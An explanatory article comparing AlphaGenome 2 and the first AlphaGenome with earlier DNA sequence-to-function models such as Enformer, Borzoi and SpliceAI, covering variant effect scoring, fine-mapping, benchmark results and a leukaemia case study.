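# AlphaGenome 2 compared with the first AlphaGenome and rival DNA sequence models

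## How models predict the effect of a DNA change

AlphaGenome 2 is an artificial-intelligence model that predicts how a stretch of DNA, or a change in it, affects gene activity in a chosen tissue or cell type. Google DeepMind released it on 11 November 2026. The first AlphaGenome came out as a preprint in June 2025 and in the journal *Nature* in January 2026. Both are sequence-to-function models, which take a DNA sequence as input and predict the laboratory measurements of gene regulation that researchers would get from it. Kathail and Bajwa (2024), in *Leveraging genomic deep learning models for non-coding variant effect prediction*, distinguish these from DNA language models, which learn to predict missing or next DNA letters without any laboratory measurements. Geneticists use both kinds of model mainly to help work out what DNA changes associated with diseases and other traits do. The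 list of such changes is very long, and the effects of most are unknown.

### Where trait-associated variants lie

The human genome has about three billion letters, each A, C, G or T. About 2% of it codes for proteins, according to *DNA-binding factor footprints and enhancer RNAs identify functional non-coding genetic variants*. A variant is a place where people's DNA differs, most often by a single letter. To find the variants that matter, researchers run genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which record variants across the genomes of many thousands of people and test each one for a statistical link to a trait such as height or diabetes. *The NHGRI-EBI GWAS Catalog* reports that by late 2024 the main public catalogue of these studies held more than 625,000 lead associations for over 15,000 traits.

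Over 90% of trait-associated variants lie in non-coding DNA, according to *Approaches for establishing the function of regulatory genetic variants involved in disease*. Much of this is expected, because more than 98% of all observed human variation is non-coding, as Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. The position of trait-associated variants within non-coding DNA is more informative, because they cluster in the stretches that control genes. In *Accurate Promoter and Enhancer Identification*, researchers compared the GWAS catalogue with maps of regulatory DNA from 127 cell types and tissues, and found 37% of trait-associated variants in potential enhancers and 7% in potential promoters (the two main kinds of control element). The researchers expect these shares to be underestimates, since the catalogued variant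 is often only a marker for a nearby variant that affects the trait.

Natural selection probably contributes as well. A DNA change that damages a protein affects every cell that makes it, and such changes tend to stay rare. A change that slightly raises or lowers the amount of a protein in a single tissue does less harm and can become common enough for a GWAS to detect.

### How non-coding DNA controls a gene

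To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, a step called transcription. Copying starts at the promoter, a stretch of DNA at the front of the gene. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short letter patterns (motifs) in the promoter and raise or lower the rate of copying. They also bind to enhancers, which may lie hundreds of thousands of letters away and touch the promoter because the DNA between them loops out. A one-letter change inside a motif can make a transcription factor bind less tightly or create a new binding site.

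A transcription factor also has to reach its motif. DNA in the cell is wound around proteins called histones, and most factors cannot reach tightly packed stretches. Chromatin accessibility is how open a given stretch of DNA is. *Index and biological spectrum of human DNase I hypersensitive sites* (Meuleman, Muratov and colleagues, 2020) mapped about 3.6 million accessible sites across 438 human cell and tissue types and states. Only some of these sites are open in any one kind of cell. Chemical marks on the histones correlate with how tightly the DNA is packed. H3K27ac, for example, occurs at active enhancers and promoters.

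Methylation is a chemical tag on the DNA itself, usually on a C followed by a G (a CpG site). Genes with heavily methylated promoters are usually silent, partly because the tag blocks some transcription factors and partly because it attracts proteins that pack the DNA more tightly.

After copying a gene into RNA, the cell splices the RNA by cutting out the introns and joining the remaining pieces, the exons, into the finished message. Short sequences at the ends of each intron mark where to cut, and a variant there can make the cell skip an exon or cut in the wrong place. In an example from Avsec and colleagues, one donor had a four-letter deletion in the gene *DLG1*, and the gene's RNA in that donor's artery tissue was missing an exon.

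Nearly every cell in a body carries the same DNA, but a neuron and a liver cell contain different transcription factors and keep different stretches of DNA open. A variant that breaks a motif has no effect in a cell that lacks the matching factor or keeps the motif packed away. One common variant linked to fetal haemoglobin levels sits in an enhancer specific to the red-blood-cell lineage, so liver or brain tissue would be a poor place to look for its effect. *Rare variant association studies* notes that variants associated with multiple sclerosis fall disproportionately in DNA that is regulatory in immune cells, so the disease may begin in those cells.

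### Assays and genome tracks

Researchers measure each of these steps with a different laboratory method, or assay. Most assays produce millions of short DNA reads, which software matches to their places in the genome and counts. The result is a genome track, which gives a value, such as RNA level or accessibility, for each position along the genome. The table lists the main assays and the resolution at which AlphaGenome 2 predicts each one, according to Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata*.

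| Assay | What it measures | Resolution in AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | RNA fragments at each position, and so how much RNA each gene yields and how the cell splices it | 1 letter |
| CAGE | The capped front ends of RNA molecules, which pile up where transcription starts | 1 letter |
| ATAC-seq | Places where an enzyme can insert itself into the DNA, a sign of open chromatin | 1 letter |
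| DNase-seq | Places where an enzyme can cut the DNA, also a sign of open chromatin | 1 letter |
| ChIP-seq | DNA that an antibody pulls out along with one transcription factor or histone mark | 128 letters |
| Bisulfite sequencing | The share of DNA copies with a methyl tag at each CpG site | 1 letter |
| Hi-C | Pairs of DNA stretches that lie close together in the folded chromosome | 2,048 letters |

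Hi-C differs from the other assays because it measures pairs of positions in the DNA, so its values form a two-dimensional map rather than a line. A modality is one kind of measurement, and several assays can share it. For example, ATAC-seq and DNase-seq both measure chromatin accessibility. A track is narrower than a modality, so RNA-seq in the liver is one track (or two, if the assay distinguishes the two DNA strands) and RNA-seq in the lung is another.

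### Bulk tissue and single cells

In a bulk assay, researchers measure all the cells in a piece of tissue together. The resulting track is an average, so rare cells have very little effect on it. Suppose that every cell in a sample yields 100 units of RNA from some gene, and that a variant doubles the amount only in an immune cell type that makes up 5% of the sample. The tissue average rises only from 100 to 105, a change easily lost in the noise.

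Single-cell assays avoid the averaging by attaching a different DNA barcode to the material from each cell before sequencing. The resulting data are sparse because the assay detects only a fraction of the RNA molecules in any one cell, so a zero may mean that the gene is off or that its RNA was not detected. Researchers therefore pool the measurements from many cells of the same type into a pseudobulk, a single profile that is as smooth as a bulk track but covers only one cell type.

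Google DeepMind pooled cells by the cell-type labels supplied with each dataset, after matching those labels to a standard vocabulary, so a pseudobulk can be no more specific than its labels. If a dataset labels both resting and activated cells "T cell", the pseudobulk blends the two. AlphaGenome 2's single-cell RNA data also give only one number per gene, without the letter-by-letter profile of bulk RNA-seq, so they don't show splicing.

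### From predicted tracks to a variant effect score

Developers train a sequence-to-function model on stretches of the reference genome, the standard human sequence, adjusting the model until its output resembles the measured tracks. They then test it on regions they kept out of training. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe a successful model as a "virtual assay" that researchers can run on sequences nobody has tested in the laboratory.

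That makes scoring a variant simple in principle. The researcher runs the model once on the sequence with the reference letter and once with the alternative letter, and compares the two predictions. The comparison covers only the positions that matter for the assay in question, and for RNA these are the exons of a gene. If the mean predicted RNA over a gene's exons in liver is 120 with the reference letter and 150 with the alternative, the variant effect score is

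log2(150 / 120) = log2(1.25) = 0.32.

No change gives 0, a doubling gives 1 and a halving gives −1. The logarithm gives rises and falls by the same factor scores of equal size, and it makes changes comparable between genes with little RNA and genes with a lot. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives AlphaGenome 2's formula as log(mean(ALT) + 0.001) − log(mean(REF) + 0.001), where ALT and REF are the two predictions and the small constant keeps the formula defined when a prediction is zero. If "log" here means the natural logarithm, the same change scores 0.22. Changing the base multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking of variants stays the same.

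Other modalities use other windows and formulas. For ATAC-seq, the software adds up the predicted signal in the 501 letters centred on the variant and takes log2((sum(ALT) + 1) / (sum(REF) + 1)). Histone marks spread more widely, so their window is 2,001 letters. For splice sites, the score is the largest absolute change in predicted probability anywhere in the gene, so it doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell. Insertions and deletions need an extra step because the two sequences no longer line up. The software gives deleted letters a signal of zero and combines inserted letters into a single position, keeping their highest value.

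Avsec and colleagues used the first AlphaGenome to examine an A-to-C change near the gene *APOL4*. The model gave the change an expression score of −1.52 in colon tissue, and people who carry the C do have less *APOL4* RNA, with an estimated effect of −0.709. The two numbers are on different scales, so only their signs and their rank among other variants can be compared. The team then changed the letters around the variant one by one in the model's input. The resulting predictions suggested that the C disrupts a splice site, which produces a faulty transcript and leads to less RNA. A splicing fault can therefore first appear as a drop in expression, which is one reason to check several modalities for the same variant.

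One mutation found in leukaemia patients replaces a C with ACG about 7,500 letters from *TAL1*, a gene that drives the cancer when it is too active. For blood progenitor cells, the first AlphaGenome predicted more activating histone marks at the mutation, fewer repressive marks near the start of *TAL1* and more *TAL1* RNA. These predictions fit earlier experiments, which had found a new enhancer at the mutation. The model's output also suggested that the mutation creates the enhancer by adding a binding motif for the transcription factor MYB. Across all RNA-seq tracks, the predicted effects of this and other *TAL1* mutations differed most from those of scrambled controls in thymus and blood progenitors, the tissues closest to the disease.

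Two well-chosen cases prove little about the average variant. A model trained on the reference genome learns from differences between places in the genome, but scoring a variant means comparing two sequences that are identical except for a letter or so. Success at the first task does not guarantee success at the second. Nagai and colleagues find that models which do well on unseen regions can still behave inconsistently when the sequence or the cellular context changes. *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* ranks differences between genes within one cell type as the easiest to predict, differences in a gene between cell types as harder, and differences between people as the hardest.

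Much of gene regulation is common to all cells, so a model trained on many cell types at once can cut most of its training error by learning the shared part well, even if it learns the differences between cell types poorly. Its overall accuracy then looks strong, but it makes nearly the same prediction for closely related cell types. AlphaGenome 2's developers set out to fix this weakness.

### Linkage disequilibrium and fine-mapping

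To check whether variant scores are right, researchers need variants with known effects, which are scarce. A GWAS does not identify them directly, because people inherit DNA in long blocks. Neighbouring variants therefore tend to be inherited together, and the resulting correlation between them is called linkage disequilibrium. If one variant in a block raises the risk of a disease, dozens of harmless neighbours will also show an association. The variant with the strongest association, called the lead variant, may well be one of these harmless neighbours.

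The same problem affects expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), which are variants statistically associated with a gene's expression level. An eQTL study is like a GWAS, but with a gene's RNA level in place of the disease. The most widely used data come from the Genotype–Tissue Expression project (GTEx), which measured RNA in dozens of tissues from deceased donors. An eQTL is closer than a GWAS hit to what the models predict, because it links a variant to a gene, a tissue and a direction of effect. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues note in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that such studies do not cleanly separate causal variants from their neighbours, have little statistical power for rare variants, and cover few tissues beyond the accessible ones. Single-cell atlases cover far more cell types but usually have too few donors to map eQTLs,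 though larger cohorts such as TenK10K have begun to change that.

Fine-mapping uses statistics to try to identify the causal variant in its block. *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits* describes Bayesian methods that give each variant a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit if that variant has an effect than if it has none. The simplest version assumes that the region has exactly one causal variant and that all candidates are equally likely beforehand. The probability that a variant is causal is then its Bayes factor divided by the sum of all the candidates' Bayes factors. For example, three variants with Bayes factors of 900, 90 and 10 have probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Geneticists call this probability the posterior inclusion probability, or PIP. Benchmarks commonly treat variants with a PIP above about 0.9 as causal and take their controls from variants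 with a very low PIP.

Fine-mapping now works at scale. In *Diversity and scale*, researchers with the VA Million Veteran Program, a study of US military veterans, started with 25,953 pairs of a genome region and a trait, and identified 15,045 pairs of a single variant and a trait with a posterior inclusion probability (PIP) above 0.95.

These probabilities are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them, though. *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants* showed in simulations that common methods give miscalibrated PIPs and too many false discoveries when the true genetic pattern differs from the one the method assumes. The linkage data matter just as much. *Combining evidence from Mendelian randomization and colocalization* fine-mapped the cholesterol gene *PCSK9* using association results from Iceland, but used British linkage data because no Icelandic data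 were available. The method returned nine "causal" variants, each with a probability above 95%, and some had almost no association with the trait when tested alone.

A putatively causal variant is one that fine-mapping marks as the likely cause. Benchmarks treat it as the right answer, usually without a laboratory test of that variant. Gayoso and colleagues point out that reporter assays test DNA outside its natural chromatin, and that editing the genome of living cells is practical only for a limited number of places and cell types. Models have an advantage because a researcher changes one letter of the input at a time, so linkage disequilibrium does not affect the score. A model's errors should therefore have different causes from those of fine-mapping, which makes agreement between the two on a variant better evidence than either alone.

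### Precision and recall

A typical benchmark mixes putatively causal variants with controls and checks how well a model's scores separate them. According to *Integrative Single-Cell Epigenomic Atlas Annotates the Regulatory Genome*, TraitGym matches each fine-mapped variant with nine controls that have similar properties. In a benchmark with 100 putatively causal variants and 900 controls, a model might score 50 variants above a chosen threshold, 45 of them from the causal group. Precision is the share of variants above the threshold that are in the causal group, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Recall is the share of the causal group that scores above the threshold, here 45 of 100, or 45%. If a lower threshold included 160 variants, 80 of them from the causal group, recall would rise to 80% and precision would fall to 50%.

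Precision and recall can be traded for each other, so a single figure must report one at a fixed value of the other. Recall at 90% precision is the share of true cases found when the threshold is set so that 90% of reported cases are true. Gayoso and colleagues use it for one of their main comparisons. The measure suits a laboratory that will follow up only a few variants and can tolerate few false ones.

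Mislabeled variants limit the precision a model can reach. If 100 variants each have a well-calibrated posterior inclusion probability (PIP) of 0.9, about ten are not causal. A perfect model would predict no effect for those ten, and the benchmark would wrongly count them as misses. Precision also depends on the number of controls. Random guessing has a precision of 50% with one control per causal variant and 10% with nine. The same model can therefore score very differently on two benchmarks, so models can only be compared fairly on the same set of variants.

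## From Enformer and Borzoi to the first AlphaGenome, 2021 to January 2026

Before 2025, computing limits usually forced anyone building a sequence-to-function model to choose between a long input and a fine output. A model needs a long input to take in enhancers, which can lie hundreds of thousands of letters from the genes they control. It also needs a fine output, because a splice site or a binding motif is only a few letters long and an average over 128 letters blurs it. Avsec and colleagues contrast SpliceAI and similar models, which made a prediction for every letter but took in 10,000 letters or fewer, with Enformer and Borzoi, which took in roughly 200,000 to 500,000 letters but gave only one value for every 128 letters (Enformer) or 32 letters (Borzoi).

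A model that covered many modalities could predict several effects of a variant at once, but on some tasks, especially splicing, it did worse than a model built for that task alone. A geneticist who wanted the best available predictions for splicing, chromatin accessibility and chromosome folding had to run a separate model for each and reconcile the scores.

### Enformer and Borzoi

DeepMind and the biotechnology company Calico published Enformer in October 2021. Earlier models relied on convolution, in which a small filter slides along the sequence and combines neighbouring letters. Combining information from distant stretches of DNA takes many such layers, and the best earlier model, Basenji2, could use only DNA within 20,000 letters of a gene's start. Enformer used attention layers, in which each position takes a weighted sum over all the others, so information from an enhancer can reach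 a promoter in one step. Avsec, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, estimate that attention extended the model's reach to 100,000 letters on either side of a gene's start and raised the share of known enhancer-gene pairs within reach from 47% to 84%.

The computation attention requires grows with the number of pairs of positions. Enformer took in 196,608 letters and first used convolution and pooling to shorten them to 1,536 positions of 128 letters each. This gave about 2.4 million pairs, compared with 38.7 billion at single-letter resolution. Its developers judged finer resolution intractable on the hardware of the time, so Enformer gave one value per 128-letter bin, for the middle 114,688 letters of its input. It had 5,313 human and 1,643 mouse tracks, covering transcription factor binding, histone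 marks, accessibility and CAGE. It had no RNA-seq tracks, and so no direct output for splicing.

On genes kept out of training, Enformer raised the correlation between predicted and measured CAGE expression from Basenji2's 0.81 to 0.85. Repeat experiments correlate with each other at about 0.94, so Enformer closed roughly a third of the gap. It is less clear how much of this gain came from distant DNA. Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, masked the outer parts of Enformer's input and measured how far its accuracy fell. Wider windows consistently improved accuracy, but most of the window had very little effect on predicted expression, so a model whose input is long enough to include distant enhancers may still make little use of them.

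Borzoi, published in January 2025, added RNA-seq. RNA-seq is harder to predict than CAGE or accessibility, because a read at the far end of a gene may lie hundreds of thousands of letters from the promoter that produced it. The signal also depends on how often the cell copies the gene, how it splices the RNA, where it ends the RNA and how long the RNA lasts. Linder, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) write in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model of gene regulation* that single-letter output would have been ideal, but that they gave up some resolution to take in longer sequences. Borzoi took in about 524,000 letters and predicted in bins of 32 letters.

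Borzoi kept Enformer's core, which applies attention at 128-letter resolution. It added two steps that each doubled the resolution, first to 64 letters and then to 32, and restored finer detail from the early convolutional layers. Its training data included 866 human and 279 mouse RNA-seq datasets from ENCODE, a public collection of regulatory measurements, as well as samples from GTEx and the data used to train Enformer.

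Borzoi's predictions of gene expression, averaged over four trained copies of the model, correlated with measurements at 0.87 across held-out genes. When Linder and colleagues subtracted each gene's average across all samples, leaving only differences between tissues and cell types, the correlation fell to 0.58. Borzoi was much better at predicting which genes are generally active than in which tissues or cell types they are more active. It also predicted differences in splicing between tissues poorly.

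### The specialists

SpliceAI, from 2019, was a separate model for splicing. It uses 10,000 letters of surrounding sequence to predict whether each letter of a gene is a splice donor (the start of an intron), a splice acceptor (the end of one) or neither. *Predicting splicing from primary sequence with deep learning* (Jaganathan, 2020) reports that 95% of the predicted sites are correct when the model predicts as many sites as there are real ones. To score a variant, SpliceAI compares its predictions with and without the change and takes the largest difference within 50 letters of the variant.

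The developers tested SpliceAI on new mutations in people with autism. They sequenced RNA from blood-derived cells of patients with a predicted splicing mutation, and found the abnormal splicing in 21 of the 28 whose cells made enough of the relevant RNA. Some of the other seven may have abnormal splicing only in the brain, which the team could not sample. For mutations that affect at least 30% of a gene's RNA copies, SpliceAI found 71% of those near exons but 41% of those deep inside introns.

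ChromBPNet was a specialised model of chromatin accessibility with single-letter resolution. The enzymes in ATAC-seq and DNase-seq cut some letter patterns more readily than others even where the DNA is equally open, and ChromBPNet modelled this bias separately from the accessibility signal. It could also detect footprints, the short protected gaps that a bound transcription factor leaves in the data, whereas 32-letter or 128-letter bins blur them.

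Orca predicted how chromosomes fold, which neither Enformer nor Borzoi did. Its one-million-letter version produced a contact map of 250 by 250 bins, each 4,000 letters wide.

| Model | Year | Input in letters | Finest output in letters | Main outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpliceAI | 2019 | 10,000 around each letter | 1 | Splice sites |
| Enformer | 2021 | 196,608 | 128 | CAGE, accessibility, histone marks, transcription factor binding |
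| Orca | 2022 | 1,000,000 (one of several versions) | 4,000 | Contact maps |
| ChromBPNet | 2024 | A short local window | 1 | Accessibility |
| Borzoi | 2025 | About 524,000 | 32 | Enformer's outputs and RNA-seq |
| First AlphaGenome | 2025 | 1,048,576 | 1 | All of the above, splice site usage and splice junctions |

### One million letters in, 5,930 tracks out

Google DeepMind launched the first AlphaGenome on 25 June 2025 as a service that researchers could call from their own programs (Avsec and Latysheva, *AlphaGenome*, 2025), and later added downloadable weights for non-commercial use. The preprint (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, *AlphaGenome*) describes a network of about 450 million parameters with an encoder, a transformer and a decoder.

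The input is 2^20 (1,048,576) letters of DNA and a label for the species, human or mouse. The developers chose this length because in 465 of 471 enhancer-gene pairs confirmed in the laboratory, the enhancer lies within a million letters of the gene.

The encoder's first layer scans windows of 15 letters and describes each letter and its surroundings with 768 numbers. Seven rounds of convolution and pooling follow, and each round halves the length by keeping the larger of every two neighbouring values. This reduces the million letters to 8,192 positions, each representing 128 letters with 1,536 numbers. Before each halving, the network saves a copy of its current description of the sequence.

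The transformer then exchanges information between distant positions. Each of its nine attention blocks compares about 67 million pairs drawn from 8,192 positions. The network also maintains a 512 by 512 grid, in which each cell describes a pair of 2,048-letter stretches. It uses this grid to produce the contact maps and to adjust the transformer's attention weights between the corresponding positions.

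The decoder restores the original length in seven doublings. At each doubling, it adds the copy that the encoder saved at that length, through a link called a skip connection. These copies show exactly where a motif sits within its 128 letters, which pooling had discarded. Repeating each value would restore the million positions but not this detail. The final description of each letter combines exact local sequence from the encoder with long-range context from the transformer. Borzoi had used skip connections to go from 128-letter to 32-letter resolution. The first AlphaGenome extended them to single letters, while the computationally intensive attention step stayed at 128.

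Even so, a million letters at full resolution was too much for one chip during training, so the developers split each sequence into eight pieces of 131,072 letters and put each on its own core of a TPU, Google's AI chip. Each piece also included 1,024 letters from its neighbours to give convolutions near the edges enough context. A training run used 512 cores and took about four hours.

For most outputs, the last step uses a separate set of weights for each track to turn the description of a position into a predicted value. The table gives the number of tracks for each of the 11 output types, which the developers call modalities.

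| Output | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Resolution in letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA-seq | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| CAGE | 546 | 188 | 1 |
| PRO-cap (newly started RNA) | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| DNase-seq | 305 | 67 | 1 |
| ATAC-seq | 167 | 18 | 1 |
| Splice sites | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Histone marks | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
| Transcription factor binding | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
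| Contact maps | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |
| Total | 5,930 | 1,128 | |

Nearly half of the human tracks measure histone marks or transcription factor binding. Training minimised the errors on all output types together. The developers also added a small penalty to the RNA-seq training that compares how each gene's expression is spread across tissues, which pushes the model to learn how tissues differ.

### Predicting which splice sites join

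SpliceAI gives each letter a probability of being a splice site. When a donor can join either of two acceptors, these separate scores do not show how often it joins each one. The first AlphaGenome predicts splicing at three levels. Splice site prediction gives the probability that a letter is a donor or an acceptor. Splice site usage is the share of RNA copies in a given tissue that use a site instead of skipping it. Splice junction prediction estimates how many RNA-seq reads will span a particular donor-acceptor pair.

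To predict splice junctions, the network represents each candidate site, up to 512 per strand, as a list of numbers adjusted for the tissue and the site's position in the genome. It multiplies each number for a donor by the matching number for an acceptor and adds the products, with a larger total meaning a stronger junction. Repeating this for every pair gives a table of donors against acceptors for each tissue. Training compares this table with one of junction counts from real RNA.

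Suppose the model predicts 80 reads joining a donor to acceptor A and 20 joining it to acceptor B. Acceptor A then has 80% of the donor's junction reads. If a variant changes the prediction to 30 and 60, A's share falls to 33%, and the output shows both the loss at A and the gain at B. For the four-letter deletion in *DLG1* that makes artery cells skip an exon, the model predicted the loss of the junctions on both sides of the exon and a new junction that bypasses it.

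### Distilling 64 teachers into one student

The developers trained two sets of models on the measured tracks. They trained four models on three-quarters of the reference genome each, and tested how well each model predicted tracks for DNA outside its training set. They trained another 64 on the whole genome to serve as teachers for the model they would release.

In *AlphaGenome*, a 2026 conference talk, Kosiorek points out that the training data amount to just two examples, the human and mouse reference genomes. The teacher models are therefore never trained on mutations, a weakness they share with any model trained only on reference DNA.

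Distillation works around this by training a new model, the student, to reproduce the teachers' predictions instead of the measurements. Since the teachers can predict results for any sequence, the student can train on altered DNA. The developers changed 4% of the letters at random and added occasional insertions, deletions and inversions of up to 20 letters. Each of 64 graphics processors held one frozen teacher and a copy of the student. Averaging the updates across all 64 pushed the student towards the teachers' average prediction, in which many of their errors cancel out. This stage took about three days.

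The student scores a variant across all tracks in under a second on one NVIDIA H100 processor, far less time than an ensemble of separate models would need. On some tests it matched or outperformed an average of four teachers. The random mutations contributed to this, since without them the student's score for predicting whether an eQTL raises or lowers expression fell by 0.06. But distillation cannot correct an error that all the teachers share, because the student is not trained on measurements.

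### How the first AlphaGenome scored

Avsec and colleagues compared the first AlphaGenome with the strongest outside model for each task, in 24 tests of track prediction and 26 of variant effect prediction. The track tests used the models trained on part of the genome, and the variant tests used the student model. AlphaGenome beat the best rival on 22 of the 24 track tests. It matched or beat the best rival on 24 of the 26 variant tests in the 2025 preprint, and on 25 in the *Nature* paper of 28 January 2026.

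The developers summarise many of these results as relative improvements:

relative improvement = (AlphaGenome's score − rival's score) / (rival's score − score of random guessing).

This can make modest differences look large. A rise from 0.71 to 0.75 counts as an improvement of nearly a fifth when guessing scores 0.50. The underlying scores are more informative, so the table gives several from the *Nature* paper. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The auROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The auPRC summarises precision over all levels of recall, and the score expected from random guessing equals the share of positive cases in the test. Pangolin is another model specialised for splicing.

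| Test | Measure | First AlphaGenome | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and direction of eQTL effects | Spearman correlation | 0.49 | 0.39 (Borzoi) |
| Direction of eQTL effects | auROC | 0.80 | 0.75 (Borzoi) |
| Choice between alternative RNA end points | Spearman correlation | 0.894 | 0.790 (Borzoi) |
| Disease variants deep in introns or silent in the protein | auPRC | 0.66 | 0.64 (Pangolin) |
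| Splicing variants in a laboratory assay (MFASS) | auPRC | 0.51 | 0.54 (Pangolin) |

The first AlphaGenome's clearest gain over Borzoi was in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression. At a threshold where 90% of the predicted directions were right, it covered 41% of GTEx eQTLs and Borzoi covered 19%. Direction also accounts for most of the correlation in the table's first row. Over 17,675 fine-mapped eQTLs, the Spearman correlation was 0.50 with signs included, but only 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues compared the sizes of the effects without their signs. The model often predicted the direction correctly but, across the whole set, barely distinguished large effects from small ones. It did better on variants that affect accessibility in people of African ancestry, where the Pearson correlations were 0.74 with signs and 0.45 without.

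Picking out the causal variant was harder than predicting the direction of its effect. Without extra training, the first AlphaGenome was about level with Borzoi at separating fine-mapped eQTLs from control variants at similar distances from the gene. When the developers trained a simple classifier on its scores from several modalities, the auROC rose from 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the same approach with Borzoi. The classifier did worse with RNA-seq scores alone, so the other modalities helped identify which variants alter expression.

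Knowing whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression can help to interpret a GWAS. The developers took 18,537 credible sets, which are groups of variants that probably include the causal one for some trait, and tested whether the model could predict the direction of change in a plausible target gene. At a threshold that gave 80% accuracy on eQTLs, it predicted a direction for at least one variant in 49% of the sets. That figure is generous, since the variant may not be the causal one. Weighting the predictions by each variant's probability of being causal reduced the share to 11%. The sets the model resolved were mostly different from those that a standard statistical comparison with eQTL data could resolve, so the two methods complement each other. The model's advantage was greatest for rare variants, which eQTL studies have little power to detect.

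The first AlphaGenome outperformed specialist models by varying margins. Its correlation on contact maps was 6.3% higher than Orca's, and 42.3% higher for differences between two cell types. It was 8.0% better than ChromBPNet at predicting the direction of accessibility effects, averaged over five datasets. It also outperformed ChromBPNet at predicting accessibility tracks, by 1.6% for ATAC-seq and 9.5% for DNase-seq, in a comparison limited to five experiments. Its lead over Borzoi in predicting differences in gene expression between cell types shrank from 17.4% in the preprint to 14.7% in the *Nature* version.

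The first AlphaGenome scored lower than Pangolin on MFASS, an assay in which researchers insert exons with rare variants into small artificial genes and measure whether cells still splice them properly. Pangolin scored 0.54, the first AlphaGenome 0.51, and SpliceAI and another specialist, DeltaSplice, 0.49 each. An artificial gene lacks the exon's natural surroundings, so a million letters of context may be of little use. The MFASS scores are the same in both versions of the paper, so the extra success in *Nature* must come from another test, probably the one for picking out causal eQTLs without extra training, where the two models were very close.

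These figures all come from the developers, who also chose the tests; outside groups published their own evaluations in 2026. To compare track predictions fairly with Borzoi's, the developers used the same division of the genome and fine-tuned their model on Borzoi's training data, but the eQTL comparison had no such control. Borzoi was trained on only two or three GTEx samples per tissue, whereas the first AlphaGenome was trained on an average over all the donors that passed quality control. Some of AlphaGenome's lead on GTEx eQTLs may therefore come from better data rather than the network's design.

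The developers also retrained the model with parts of the design changed. Single-letter training targets clearly helped with splicing and accessibility tracks but made little difference to contact maps, histone marks or variant scores that average over a whole gene. Models trained on sequences of a million letters did better than models trained on 32,000 or fewer, even when both had the full million at test time. Training on many modalities helped with eQTLs, while accessibility data alone were enough to predict variants that affect accessibility.

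Longer input sequences did not solve the problem of distant enhancers. The developers tested the first AlphaGenome against an experiment in which researchers had silenced candidate enhancers one at a time and recorded which genes changed in activity. It identified the confirmed enhancer-gene links better than Borzoi, especially beyond 10,000 letters. It came within 1% of the extended version of ENCODE-rE2G, a model trained for this task on data from the same cell line, and scored far above the simpler DNase-seq version. But both AlphaGenome and Borzoi underestimated the effect of very distant enhancers, and the developers list elements more than 100,000 letters away as an open problem.

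### The *TAL1* mutations in leukaemia

A model that covers many modalities can predict a variant's effects from the DNA to the RNA in one run. Avsec and colleagues demonstrated this on *TAL1*, which non-coding mutations switch on in T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. Patients' mutations occur in a cluster before the start of the gene, at a single letter in one of its introns, and at a site beyond its end. Earlier research had shown that they all raise *TAL1* expression.

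The catalogue had no track for the cell in which this leukaemia begins, so the team chose the closest match, an early blood cell called the common myeloid progenitor. For the C-to-ACG insertion described earlier, the predicted changes in histone marks and RNA pointed to a new enhancer. The model also predicted more H3K36me3, a histone mark that accompanies active transcription, along the body of the gene.

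Any insertion might disturb the predictions, so the team compared the patients' insertions with random ones of the same length, and the single-letter mutation with the other possible letters at its position. The patients' mutations raised predicted *TAL1* expression more than these controls. They also formed a separate cluster when the team grouped all the variants by their predicted effects across modalities.

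To find the cause, the team changed each letter around the insertion site in turn. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters had any predicted effect on *TAL1*. In the mutated sequence, *TAL1* was predicted to respond to changes in the new binding motif for the transcription factor MYB and in a nearby motif that resembles those of the ETS family of factors. A 2014 study of the same mutation had already identified the MYB motif. Nobody yet knows what the ETS-like motif does, so it is the only part of the example that a laboratory could still use to test the model.

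*TAL1* is a favourable case, with large effects and a known answer. The team also tested 338 variants behind single-gene diseases and 1,140 behind complex traits, with nine matched controls for each. Variants with very high scores were much more likely to be causal candidates than controls. But a threshold that strict missed most candidates, particularly those from GWAS, so a low score was little evidence that a variant was not causal.

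### A fixed catalogue of outputs

Each of the 5,930 human tracks has its own weights in the network's final layers. A user can choose any of these tracks, but getting predictions for a tissue or cell type that isn't on the list requires fine-tuning the model on new measurements. Enformer had the same limit, and in 2021 Avsec and colleagues wrote that it could not generalise to cell types or assays outside its training data. Four years later, AlphaGenome offered more tracks and finer outputs, but it could still predict only the tracks it had been trained on.

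The catalogue has many gaps. It has 1,617 tracks for transcription factor binding, many of them from a few heavily studied cell lines, but only 28 contact maps, none from the blood progenitors in the *TAL1* example. The first AlphaGenome also had no CAGE track for colon. To study how variants affect the start of transcription there, *From Germline Variants to Tumor Outcome*, a study of colorectal cancer, pooled all 546 CAGE tracks and checked that the tracks closest to intestinal tissue showed effects in the same direction.

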